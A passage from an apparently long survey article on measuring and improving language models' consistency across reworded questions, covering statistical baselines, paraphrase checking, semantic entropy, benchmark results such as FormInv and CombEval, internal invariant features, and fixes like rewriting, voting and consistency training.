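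Repeated runs of one wording therefore provide a baseline. Let p(a) and q(a) be the probabilities that a model gives answer a to two wordings. Independent runs of the first wording agree with probability Σp(a)², and a run of each wording agree with probability Σp(a)q(a). It follows that

average agreement within a wording − agreement between wordings = ½ Σ(p(a) − q(a))².

This difference is never negative, and it is zero only when the two wordings have the same answer probabilities. Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time to one wording and 70% of the time to the other. Its answers to the two wordings differ 34% of the time, but its answers to repeated runs of a single wording differ 30% of the time on average. The remaining 4 percentage points come from the change of wording.

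*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares responses to repeated runs of one wording with responses to different paraphrases. It uses open-ended requests, where no two responses are likely to be identical. Across 42 models, the average similarity between responses was 0.821 for repeated runs and 0.781 for paraphrases, so most of the variation was present without any rephrasing. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the effects of randomness and rephrasing separately, first with ten random runs of one wording and then with 30 wordings and the randomness turned off.

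Turning off the randomness, as Faghih and colleagues also did, leaves two problems. Models that companies run on their own servers may still give different answers to identical requests. And if the probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, the answer changes from "yes" to "no", although a user whose answers are sampled at random would hardly notice the difference. Conversely, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a fall from 95% to 85% is a real effect but leaves the most probable answer unchanged.

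Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, divide the variation in a model's correctness into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings + variance between runs.

They ran each wording only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance. They treat their estimate for wording, which reaches half of the total for some models, as an upper limit. In the example with independent errors, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and running each wording once would make all of it look like an effect of wording, even if it came entirely from sampling.

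Paraphrases can serve as a baseline for measuring the effects of other edits. Yang and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of 919 medical cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect bias. For a fair comparison, the researchers recommend paraphrases that change about as much of the text as the other edit does.

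### How many wordings are enough

A test with many questions needs only a few wordings of each to estimate average agreement. With 1,000 questions in two wordings each, an agreement rate of 68% has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 1.5 percentage points. Estimating a model's accuracy on a single question takes far more wordings. If the model answers correctly on 80% of all the question's wordings, an estimate from five of them has a standard error of 18 points, and reducing that to 5 points takes 64 wordings.

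The gap between best and worst accuracy keeps growing as more wording styles are tested, because a larger collection usually contains more extreme ones. If accuracy varies between styles along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gap is 2.3 points with two styles, 4.7 with five and 8.2 with thirty. Some of the gap may also be due to chance. On 300 questions, the model with independent errors would show an average gap of about 5 points between five equally good styles.

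One way to check whether an estimate has settled is to recompute it from random subsets of the data. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how often AI search engines mention particular brands, ran each query ten times and then drew 2,000 random subsets of each smaller size. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the money runs out. Either method could be used for wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question are related, so 100 questions in ten wordings each are less informative than 1,000 separate questions, and the calculation of precision must allow for this. Adding wordings of one kind also doesn't show how consistent the answers are for other kinds, such as questions with spelling mistakes.

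### Checking the paraphrases

The test depends on a judgement about which wordings are equivalent. If 3% of the pairs treated as equivalent are different questions with different answers, a model that is always right will appear inconsistent on those pairs. Such errors matter most for strong models, which have few real inconsistencies.

Using GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across all wordings. When a second judge, GPT-5, also had to approve each paraphrase, this rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the weaker model Llama 3 8B, it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the stricter check leaves their findings intact, which is true of the general pattern, but the check removed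 between a third and a half of the measured inconsistency for the two stronger models.

Researchers also differ in what they count as the same question. Faghih and colleagues asked people whether two questions "ask the exact same thing", while Romanou and colleagues required only that a change preserve the expected answer and the information needed to find it. *Harder Is Better* (2026), which rewrites mathematics problems to train models, counts two problems as equivalent if they have the same final answer, the loosest of the five standards described earlier.

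Human raters usually judge whether a rewording keeps the meaning of a question, but they don't always agree. Romanou and colleagues had three experts judge whether typing errors and similar changes had removed crucial information, and the experts agreed 89% of the time. When they graded paraphrases from 1 to 5, about 98% of the grades were 4 or 5. High grades could mean that the paraphrases were good or that the raters weren't paying attention, so the researchers mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to check.

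Bad examples are just as important for testing a model that acts as a judge. If 97% of paraphrases are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 97% of the time. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people agreed with an automatic check on 97–98% of 1,072 pairs, but this figure does not measure how many bad paraphrases the check would catch. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined this problem using pairs of sentences, one supposed to be grammatical and the other not. A panel of three models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 95% of pairs in one collection, but found only 11% of the faulty pairs.

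Model judges also disagree with each other. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026), one model judged rewritten mathematics problems and related material, and kept 95.8% of the items. A judge from another company later accepted only 86% of the rewrites that were supposed to be equivalent. A judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the paraphrases, and in Brittlebench GPT-4o both wrote and judged them.

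An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. "Ann buys three red apples" implies "Ann buys three apples", but the second does not imply the first, so requiring entailment in both directions catches information that a rewrite has dropped or added. Faghih and colleagues accept a pair when the model's score is at least 0.75 in each direction. But entailment models learn mainly from statements, which can be true or false, so it is less clear what their scores mean for questions. Several small changes may also pass one at a time even though together they change the question.

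Generating wordings from a formal specification gives more certainty that they are equivalent. *TREAT* (2026) rewrites mathematical statements using fixed rules, such as replacing "a ≤ b" with "b = a + s for some s ≥ 0", and uses a solver to look for counterexamples where possible. Habibullah and colleagues used computer algebra to prove that edited formulas were equivalent to the originals, and all 20 examples they checked by hand were correct. However, these edits left the surrounding prose unchanged, so they don't test ordinary rephrasing. Formal checks may also differ from human judgment. Yu and colleagues found that their program and their human audit sometimes classified a statement differently when it contained a redundant assumption.

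Even valid paraphrases may differ from the wordings people use. Habibullah and colleagues trained two copies of a search model to find the same mathematics problem in another wording. One copy was trained on rewrites by a language model that was given the same instructions as for a public benchmark, and the other on the computer-algebra edits. On the benchmark's easiest level, the first copy found the right problem 45 percentage points more often than the second. Its lead was less than 10 points when the copies had to match problems that different countries had printed in different languages. A good score on machine-written paraphrases may therefore partly reflect familiarity with how machines paraphrase.

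### Recovering the answer with a solver

Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026), in *CombEval*, combine free rephrasing with a formal check. Their program generates counting problems in a formal language called Cofola and puts them into stiff English using templates. It then checks a more natural rewrite as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the problem as a short story, with the formal version in view.
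2. The same model translates the story back into Cofola.
3. A solver computes the answer to the translation.
4. The program accepts the story if this answer equals the original one, and otherwise tries again.

In one template, the task is to count the ways to select 7 elements from a set of 10. In the rewrite, it is to count the ways a coach can choose 7 of 10 students for a debate team. The answer to both is 120.

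Equal answers do not prove that the two versions pose the same counting problem, although Zhou and colleagues claim that this check guarantees it. If the story had asked for 3 of the 10 students, the answer would still have been 120, because choosing 3 to take is the same as choosing 7 to leave behind. The number of ways to line up five students is also 120, so a story asking for that would also pass the check. Matching answers are stronger evidence when the answer is a large, unusual number, such as 331,776 in another CombEval problem, and weakest for yes-or-no questions.

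Changing the numbers in both versions would strengthen the check, much as trying random values helps compare polynomial formulas. With 11 students, the two versions have different answers, because there are 330 ways to choose 7 students and 165 ways to choose 3.

The translation back into Cofola can also hide a fault in the story. Suppose five books stand in a row and the three mathematics books must not be "together". In Cofola, this only forbids the three from forming a single block, which leaves 84 arrangements. A reader could easily think that no two mathematics books may touch, which leaves 12. If Gemini uses the Cofola meaning, the solver recovers the original answer and the program accepts an ambiguous story. The program also rejects a good story if Gemini mistranslates it. The accepted stories are therefore ones that Gemini tends to translate as intended, which may raise its score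 on the test.

Zhou and colleagues obtained 661 accepted pairs and tested four models on 300 of them. The last column in the table follows from the other three.

| Model | Template right | Story right | Both right | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 8.0% |
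| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 3.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is about equally accurate on templates and stories, but on 15% of the problems it gets only one of them right. If its errors on the two were independent, it would get both right only 64% of the time. GPT-5.5's correctness changed on 3.5% of problems. Zhou and colleagues call its drop from 92.6% to 91.8% negligible, but that comparison leaves out problems on which only the story was right. Some of the changes in correctness may come from ambiguous stories. Others may come from variation between runs, since the test did not include repeated runs as a baseline.

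### Grouping answers by meaning

A program that compares answers as strings counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid matching and similar scoring methods. The variation shrank substantially when a language model judged the answers.

Looser matching can hide real differences. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) normalises the format of answers, then compares them as numbers, lists or formulas, depending on their type. To allow for percentages, it also counts numbers that differ by a factor of 100 as matching. This correctly matches 5% with 0.05, but a rule like this could also match 5 with 500.

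Most current methods for grouping longer answers build on semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. It measures how widely the meanings of a model's answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly:

1. Sample several answers and put the first in a group of its own.
2. Compare each further answer with a member of each existing group, using an entailment model.
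3. If the two answers imply each other, add the new answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Let pᵢ be the share of answers in group i, and compute the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose ten answers are all worded differently, but eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon. Treating every string as a separate answer gives an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, while grouping by meaning gives 0.72 bits. The 2023 version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigns to the answers in it. The 2024 work added a version that only counts answers, as in step 4, so it also works when a company does not reveal those probabilities.

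For a test of rephrasing, one can group the answers to all wordings together and then compare two quantities:

effect of wording = entropy of all answers together − average entropy within each wording.

If eight of ten answers to one wording mean Paris and two mean Lyon, while two of ten answers to another wording mean Paris and eight mean Lyon, the effect of wording is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. When two wordings have the same number of answers, this effect is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures that Yang and colleagues recommend. Like the agreement scores, it does not measure correctness.

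Small samples make estimates of semantic entropy too low because they miss rare meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that this affects both the 2023 and 2024 versions, and that a newer method corrects it by estimating how many meanings the model could have given. The error is larger for the answers to a single wording than for the answers to all wordings combined, so without a correction, rephrasing can appear to matter when it does not.

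The grouping of answers is also imperfect. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's grouping with those produced by a language model, an entailment model and a method based on numerical similarity. Each method agreed with the person on roughly 80–90% of pairs of answers. Errors of this size could easily exceed the few percentage points of inconsistency that strong models show on mathematics problems.

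Some newer methods allow answers to be partly alike. Kernel language entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes, uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups, and gives the same result as semantic entropy when the groups are clear-cut. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) keeps the groups but allows answers in a group to be similar rather than equivalent. Similarity is not an equivalence relation, since "about 100" may be close enough to "about 110", and "about 110" to "about 120", when "about 100" is too far from "about 120". The method therefore compares every pair and puts all answers linked by a chain of similar ones into one group, so a long enough chain can put two quite different answers together.

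## How consistent current language models are

Language models still change some of their answers when someone rewords a question, even when their average accuracy stays almost the same. In one of the most detailed studies, *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether reworded mathematical theorems were true.

### Nine models and 103 theorems

Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reworded each theorem about six times, with a different kind of change each time, such as reversing a comparison ("√x ≥ 0" became "0 ≤ √x") or replacing "prime" with "has exactly two divisors". Lean had verified the original theorems but not the rewordings, which were checked using computer algebra, fixed templates and human review. For some kinds of change, people read only a fifth of the rewordings. Each model had to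 reply TRUE or FALSE to every wording, with randomness turned off.

The semantic consistency rate, the share of theorems that a model judges correctly in every wording, ranged from 54.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.5% for DeepSeek V3. When Thomas and Thomas gave the models the original wording repeatedly, the answers hardly varied, so chance explains very little of the inconsistency.

Some of the failures look elementary. GPT-4o answered TRUE when asked whether every natural number divides zero, but FALSE when asked whether zero has every natural number as a divisor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered TRUE when asked whether the square root of every real number is greater than or equal to zero, but FALSE when asked whether zero is less than or equal to the square root of every real number. In ordinary mathematics, FALSE is a defensible answer to both wordings about square roots, because negative numbers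 have no real square root. The theorem is true in Lean, which defines the square root of a negative number as 0. Claude's two answers were still inconsistent, but FALSE, which was marked wrong, may have been the better one.

Some of the rewordings were wrong. One theorem states that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o turned this into the claim that a number divides a sum exactly when it divides each part, which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Two people checked 15 rewordings that changed a connective in this way and found 7 incorrect. Removing those 7 lowered the average failure rate for this kind of change from 22.2% to about 11%. Thomas and Thomas could also have caught all seven automatically by flagging any rewording that at least six of the nine models rejected after accepting the original, but this method can also discard a valid wording that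 most models misread.

All 103 theorems are true, so a model that always answered TRUE would have scored 100%. To test whether the models simply favour one answer, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 74% of the true theorems correctly in every wording, compared with 86% of the false ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 50% and 82%. Rewording therefore led both models to reject true theorems more often than to accept false ones.

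### Accuracy and the invariance gap

Thomas and Thomas also measure how much a model's correctness varies among the wordings of one theorem. If the model is right on a share p of them, its invariance gap is

√(p(1 − p)).

The gap is 0 if the model is right on every wording or on none, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the model is right on exactly half. A model that is right on six wordings out of seven has a gap of 0.35. On an initial set of 50 theorems, the average gap was 0.069 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.194 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

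More accurate models had smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.965 across the nine models. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that much of this follows from the formula for the gap. A model with overall accuracy a can't have an average gap above √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.35 at Haiku's accuracy of 86% and only 0.19 at DeepSeek V3's 96.4%. On 100 harder theorems, accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, so the limit was between 0.39 and 0.5 and constrained the gap far less. The correlation on those theorems was much weaker, at −0.415, and could be due to chance with only nine models.

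The consistency rate also depends on accuracy. If errors fell independently on seven wordings, a model with 86% accuracy would get all seven right 35% of the time, and a model with 96.4% accuracy would do so 77% of the time. That difference is larger than the 32 percentage points that Thomas and Thomas observed between Haiku and DeepSeek V3 on the 50 theorems. Both models did better than independence predicts, because a model that gets one wording of a theorem wrong is more likely to get the others wrong too.

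To reduce the influence of accuracy, Thomas and Thomas count only theorems that a model judges correctly in the original wording, and measure how often at least one rewording changes the answer. The last column of the table gives this flip rate for the 50 theorems. For most models, a rewording counts as a flip only if at most two of eight randomly sampled answers to it were right. An asterisk marks reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each of their rates comes from a single run.

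| Model | Accuracy | Right on every wording | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% | 8.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 10.0%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 78% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% | 18.4%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 66% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 35.4% |

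Only Haiku clearly differs from the other models, since the differences among the models in the middle could easily be due to the small number of theorems. Small differences in accuracy also produce large differences in flip rate. With six rewordings per theorem, a model that gets each rewording wrong 2% of the time, independently, would flip on 11% of theorems, and one that gets each wrong 8% of the time would flip on 39%. Accuracy on rewordings therefore predicts consistency fairly well on easy theorems, but an ordinary test with one wording per question does not measure it.

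### Facts, word problems and newer models

In tests outside formal mathematics, average accuracy also stays steady while individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that rephrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points. The table gives the share of questions on which a model's answers did not all receive the same label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and the other two collections contain school and competition mathematics.

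| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 28.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.9% | 36.4% | 34.0% | 24.3% |

Average accuracy stays steady because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, answered 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. The share was the same when each question was given its most common label across all wordings, but this label differed from the original wording's label on 23.1% of the questions.

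Models answered many questions correctly in at least one other wording after getting the original wording wrong. Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have knowledge they fail to retrieve. Luck could also explain this result, because a model that guesses among a few plausible answers is more likely to be right at least once in several tries than in a single try.

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models but report changes in accuracy, not in individual answers. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. Changes such as typing errors and misplaced spaces lowered it more, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that paraphrases written by GPT-4o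 may be easier for models to read than people's own wordings.

No comparable results appear to have been published for the leading models introduced in September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their accuracy on other tests doesn't show how consistent they are.

Three older findings still shape the discussion. ParaRel found in 2021 that language models often completed paraphrased statements of fact inconsistently, and the results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA show that the problem persists. FormatSpread reported in 2023 that trivial changes of format could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. Romanou and colleagues found much smaller effects in recent commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 1.9 points on average when characters such as spaces or quotation marks were added around a question, although the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6.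 GSM-Symbolic showed in 2024 that performance could vary widely when the symbols in a school mathematics problem were changed or an irrelevant clause was added. But changing the numbers in a problem makes it a different question. When Faghih and colleagues changed only the wording of such problems, average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points.

### Looking for the worst wording

The tests above use wordings chosen without regard to how the model will answer. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) instead searched for rewordings that would make a model fail. Each model received a document and a question about it, and the search changed only the question. An answer counted as a failure if it did not follow from the document.

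A rewording counted as equivalent only if a language-model judge decided that it and the original implied each other. Two people checked 150 examples using the same instructions. Their agreement with the judge about equivalence, corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64.

Sharma and colleagues applied two search methods to five commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On two collections of documents, they found a damaging rewording for between a tenth and a half of the questions that a model had first answered faithfully. On a third collection, the figure was between 35% and 70%. The documents in that collection contradict common knowledge by design, so an unfaithful answer may be true. The model declined to answer in nearly a quarter of the failures.

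These figures describe the worst wording a search could find, and ordinary users would meet such wordings less often. The search also tends to select the judge's mistakes, because a rewording is especially likely to change the answer if it subtly changes the question and the judge wrongly accepts it. Kappa values of about 0.65 are consistent with some mistakes of this kind. Sharma and colleagues describe their models as smaller, non-reasoning ones and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

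### Moral choices, reasoning and size

Moral questions have produced mixed results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models attend first to a living being or to an object when both need help. Rewording 262 of its prompts, such as by replacing "deal with first" with "attend to first", produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living being first. This result is again an average, so individual choices may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

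Changes to the grammar of a moral question can have larger effects. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) scores how much a model's ethical decisions vary with syntax, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast varied less than the non-reasoning version in five of seven areas of ethics and more in the other two. With reasoning, the score fell from 50 to 0 in one area and rose from 0 to 57 in another. The two versions may also have been trained differently, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference.

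Other comparisons give mixed results on whether reasoning helps. Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen 3 with and without long reasoning, and found that reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency on average. Thomas and Thomas found no systematic benefit on their easier theorems after allowing for accuracy, but on the harder ones the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, had the smallest invariance gaps of the nine tested. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to the instruction's wording, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's more sensitive. Reasoning plausibly helps mainly when it leads the model to work out the answer, and less when the model has to make a rough judgement.

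The effect of model size varies. Larger Qwen 3 models answered factual and mathematical questions more consistently, but larger models in the robot test tended to be less consistent than smaller ones from the same family. Sharma and colleagues found no general relationship between size and vulnerability to damaging rewordings.

### A fault in the models or in the scoring?

Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity to wording comes from the models themselves. *Flaw or Artifact?* argues that scoring methods cause much of it. One common method for multiple-choice questions calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the answer, without using the model's written reply. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a collection of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt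 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged Gemma's written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to about half a percentage point.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports this criticism. It scores each option by the most probable of several paraphrases, so that an option doesn't lose just because its wording is unusual. This narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores, including for open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It raised the probabilities of right and wrong options by similar amounts.

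However, *Flaw or Artifact?* also found that careful scoring does not remove the inconsistency. People graded answers to 50 questions from each of six collections, with every question asked in all 12 templates. Correctness was the same across all templates for only 73% of the questions. It varied for 14% of the sampled science questions on which Gemma's accuracy had barely moved, and for 48% of the sampled graduate-level science questions. The templates changed the instructions and the format of the options but not the wording of the question, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary paraphrases.

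Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested the judges that such scoring relies on. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions, and asked for an answer from a short fixed list. For example, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". Each judge received both instructions twice, so that the repeated runs could serve as a baseline.

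Compared with that baseline, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance. Judges were least stable when asked for a rating from 1 to 5, where the effect of rewording was about three times as large as on the next most affected task. Rigid matching can't explain these results, since the judges had only a few permitted answers and the researchers compared each judge with itself.

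Bellibatlu and colleagues also report an artefact in their own work. In an earlier version of the test, which they withdrew, one instruction reversed the meanings of the two answers and so exaggerated every judge's inconsistency.

The two sides mostly measure different things. Poor scoring can make a model's overall accuracy swing by tens of points when its answers have hardly changed, and better scoring removes much of that swing. Models still sometimes change their answers to particular questions, though this effect is smaller. FormInv is further evidence of this, because its models had to reply TRUE or FALSE, although some of its apparent failures came from faulty rewordings.

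### Features that survive rewording

Other researchers look inside the models for something that stays the same when the wording changes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. We can think of this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look for directions in which paraphrases barely move the point but changes of meaning move it a long way:

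1. Take a sentence, several paraphrases of it and several variants with a different meaning.
2. Record the point that each of them produces in a given layer, and subtract the original's point from it.
3. For a direction v, divide the average squared movement along v under changes of meaning by the average squared movement along v under paraphrase.
4. Keep the directions with the largest ratios.

If changes of meaning typically move the point by 3 units along a direction and paraphrases move it by 0.5, the ratio of the squared distances is 9/0.25 = 36. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) goes further and tries to build every change of meaning from a few directions in a shared set.

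A direction can easily look stable by chance. Ten paraphrases can move a point in at most ten independent directions, so in a space of 4,000 dimensions at least 3,990 independent directions will look perfectly stable. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor in step 3 to avoid dividing by values near zero, but only new paraphrases can show whether a direction is really stable. Ahtesham and Zhong report that their directions also work for styles of paraphrase not used to find them.

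Both teams also intervened directly in the models' internal representations and report that this affected the output. This suggests that models use these directions, which are therefore not just by-products of the search, but it doesn't show that the output depends only on them. If later layers used only directions that were perfectly stable across equivalent wordings, the model would give every wording the same answer. Models do change their answers, so either other directions also affect the output or the stable ones still vary slightly. One way to find out would be to take two paraphrases that get different answers, swap only the unstable parts of their representations, and see whether the answers swap too.

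### Are these the failures that theory predicts?

The failures in these tests look quite unlike the ones that computability theory predicts. The undecidability results concern infinite collections of wordings, whereas the tests mostly use short questions that people can usually recognize as equivalent immediately. For example, when "√x ≥ 0" is reversed to "0 ≤ √x", a few lines of code could put every such comparison into one standard form.

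Bastounis and colleagues also produce difficult wordings differently from these tests, building each one from the code of the program that will fail on it. A language model's code would include billions of parameters, so the wording would be far longer than any question in these tests. Their theorems apply to every program, so they can't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 flips on about nine times as many theorems as DeepSeek V3.

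In the treatment example, a program has to choose between two rates that may be equal, and tiny differences between their descriptions can change its choice. Language models partly resemble this program, because a model that is almost evenly divided between TRUE and FALSE may also change its answer after a slight rewording. But when Thomas and Thomas sampled eight answers to each wording, such borderline cases accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the flip rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all the other flips, the model reliably gave the right answer to one wording and the wrong answer to another.

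## Ways to make language models more consistent

If a model reliably gets one wording of a question right and another wrong, rewriting each question before the model answers it might help. Developers can also combine the answers to several wordings, train a model to give matching answers, or change how it processes its input. Each approach can make answers agree without making them right, or make a model give the same answer to questions that need different ones.

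### Rewriting the question first

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, tested rewriting on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. They counted a rewrite as legal if it met four conditions:

- it keeps the meaning, including all quantities, units, relations and assumptions;
- it keeps the goal and the constraints, without adding or dropping any;
- it keeps the same set of correct answers and the same answer format;
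- it gives away nothing about the answer, which the rewriting model never sees.

They tried three kinds of rewrite. Decomposition lists the subgoals of a problem without solving them. Typed reformulation presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning or checking. Concept reduction removes the story, in three versions that are each more abstract than the last.

Eight models solved 56.0% of the original problems on average. The figure rose to 83.6% when the researchers counted a problem as solved if the original or any rewrite led to a right answer. Nobody could achieve this score in practice, because it requires knowing which answers are right. More attempts also raise the score, so the researchers ran a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

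| Answers available | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| One answer to the original | 43.7% |
| Six answers to the original | 54.8% |
| One answer each to the original and five ordinary paraphrases | 60.3% |
| One answer each to the original and a stored set of the three kinds of rewrite | 76.0% |

Extra attempts therefore explain only part of the gain. Decomposition gives the fairest comparison across all eight models because each problem had only one such rewrite. It raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%.

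The effect depended heavily on the type of problem. Decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on classification problems and 8.7 on search problems, while typed reformulation lowered it by about 24 points on both. Typed reformulation worked best for optimisation, design and verification. Concept reduction raised accuracy by 33.7 points on explanation problems and 23.2 on questions about causes, but these figures are for the best of its three versions.

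Zhang and colleagues turned these patterns into a rule for choosing a rewrite without seeing the answers, and tested it on 1,064 new problems from the same collections. They rewrote 18.7% of the problems using the rule, which raised accuracy by 11.0 points on those problems and by about 2 points overall. When GPT-4o chose rewrites without the rule, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points. The method requires extra model calls to choose, write and check each rewrite.

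These results concern accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether equivalent wordings got the same answer more often. The rewriting model reads the original wording, so it may turn two equivalent wordings into different statements. Rewriting guarantees the same answer only if it turns all equivalent wordings into the same statement. Translating the question into a formal language and running a solver helps, because a correct solver gives equivalent formulas the same answer, but a mistake in the translation still gives a wrong answer.

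Rewriting a question can also remove something that matters. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered a problem about how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work, but failed after a rewrite turned it into a policy evaluation. People also sometimes disagree about which rewrites are acceptable. When two people judged 80 concept reductions, their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.34, partly because they rejected so few.

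### Voting over several wordings

A system can ask the model a question in several wordings and return the most common answer. Using six wordings requires writing five paraphrases and generating six answers instead of one.

The table above shows that voting could have helped GPT-4o-mini only a little. On 39.7% of the problems, the model answered all six wordings incorrectly, so a vote among them could not have given the right answer. Accuracy with voting would probably have been well below 60.3%, since the right answer also has to be the most common one. Taking the most common label also failed to raise Qwen 3 1.7B's accuracy in the test of misconceptions by Faghih and colleagues. A model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer to every wording, and voting can't correct that.

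The paraphrases can also make a vote less sensitive to details that change the correct answer. Suppose someone changes one detail of a famous puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong. If the model that writes the paraphrases restores the original detail in most of them, the usual answer wins the vote.

For multiple-choice questions, voting over different orders of the options avoids this problem, because a program can list every order. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) tested such a vote with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, after training it on school science questions. The model's accuracy averaged 56.3% across all orders, but it answered only 26.9% of the questions correctly in every order. Voting raised accuracy to about 60%, regardless of the starting order.

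Voting over every order takes 24 runs of the model for four options and 120 for five. Trying only the four rotations of ABCD takes fewer runs, but someone who lists the same options as ACBD gets four different orders, and the vote may change. Even a vote over all orders can vary if there is a tie, which Egressy and Stühmer broke at random. Choosing the tied option that comes first alphabetically would fix this.

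### Rewarding answers that agree

Standard training scores each answer separately. *Position* (2026) proposes training language models to be self-consistent by adding a term to the training objective that depends on how several answers relate to each other.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this idea to factual questions. The systems it trains look up documents before answering, which is a further source of inconsistency because paraphrases often retrieve different documents. Training works as follows:

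1. A language model writes six paraphrases of a question, and the model in training gives four answers to each.
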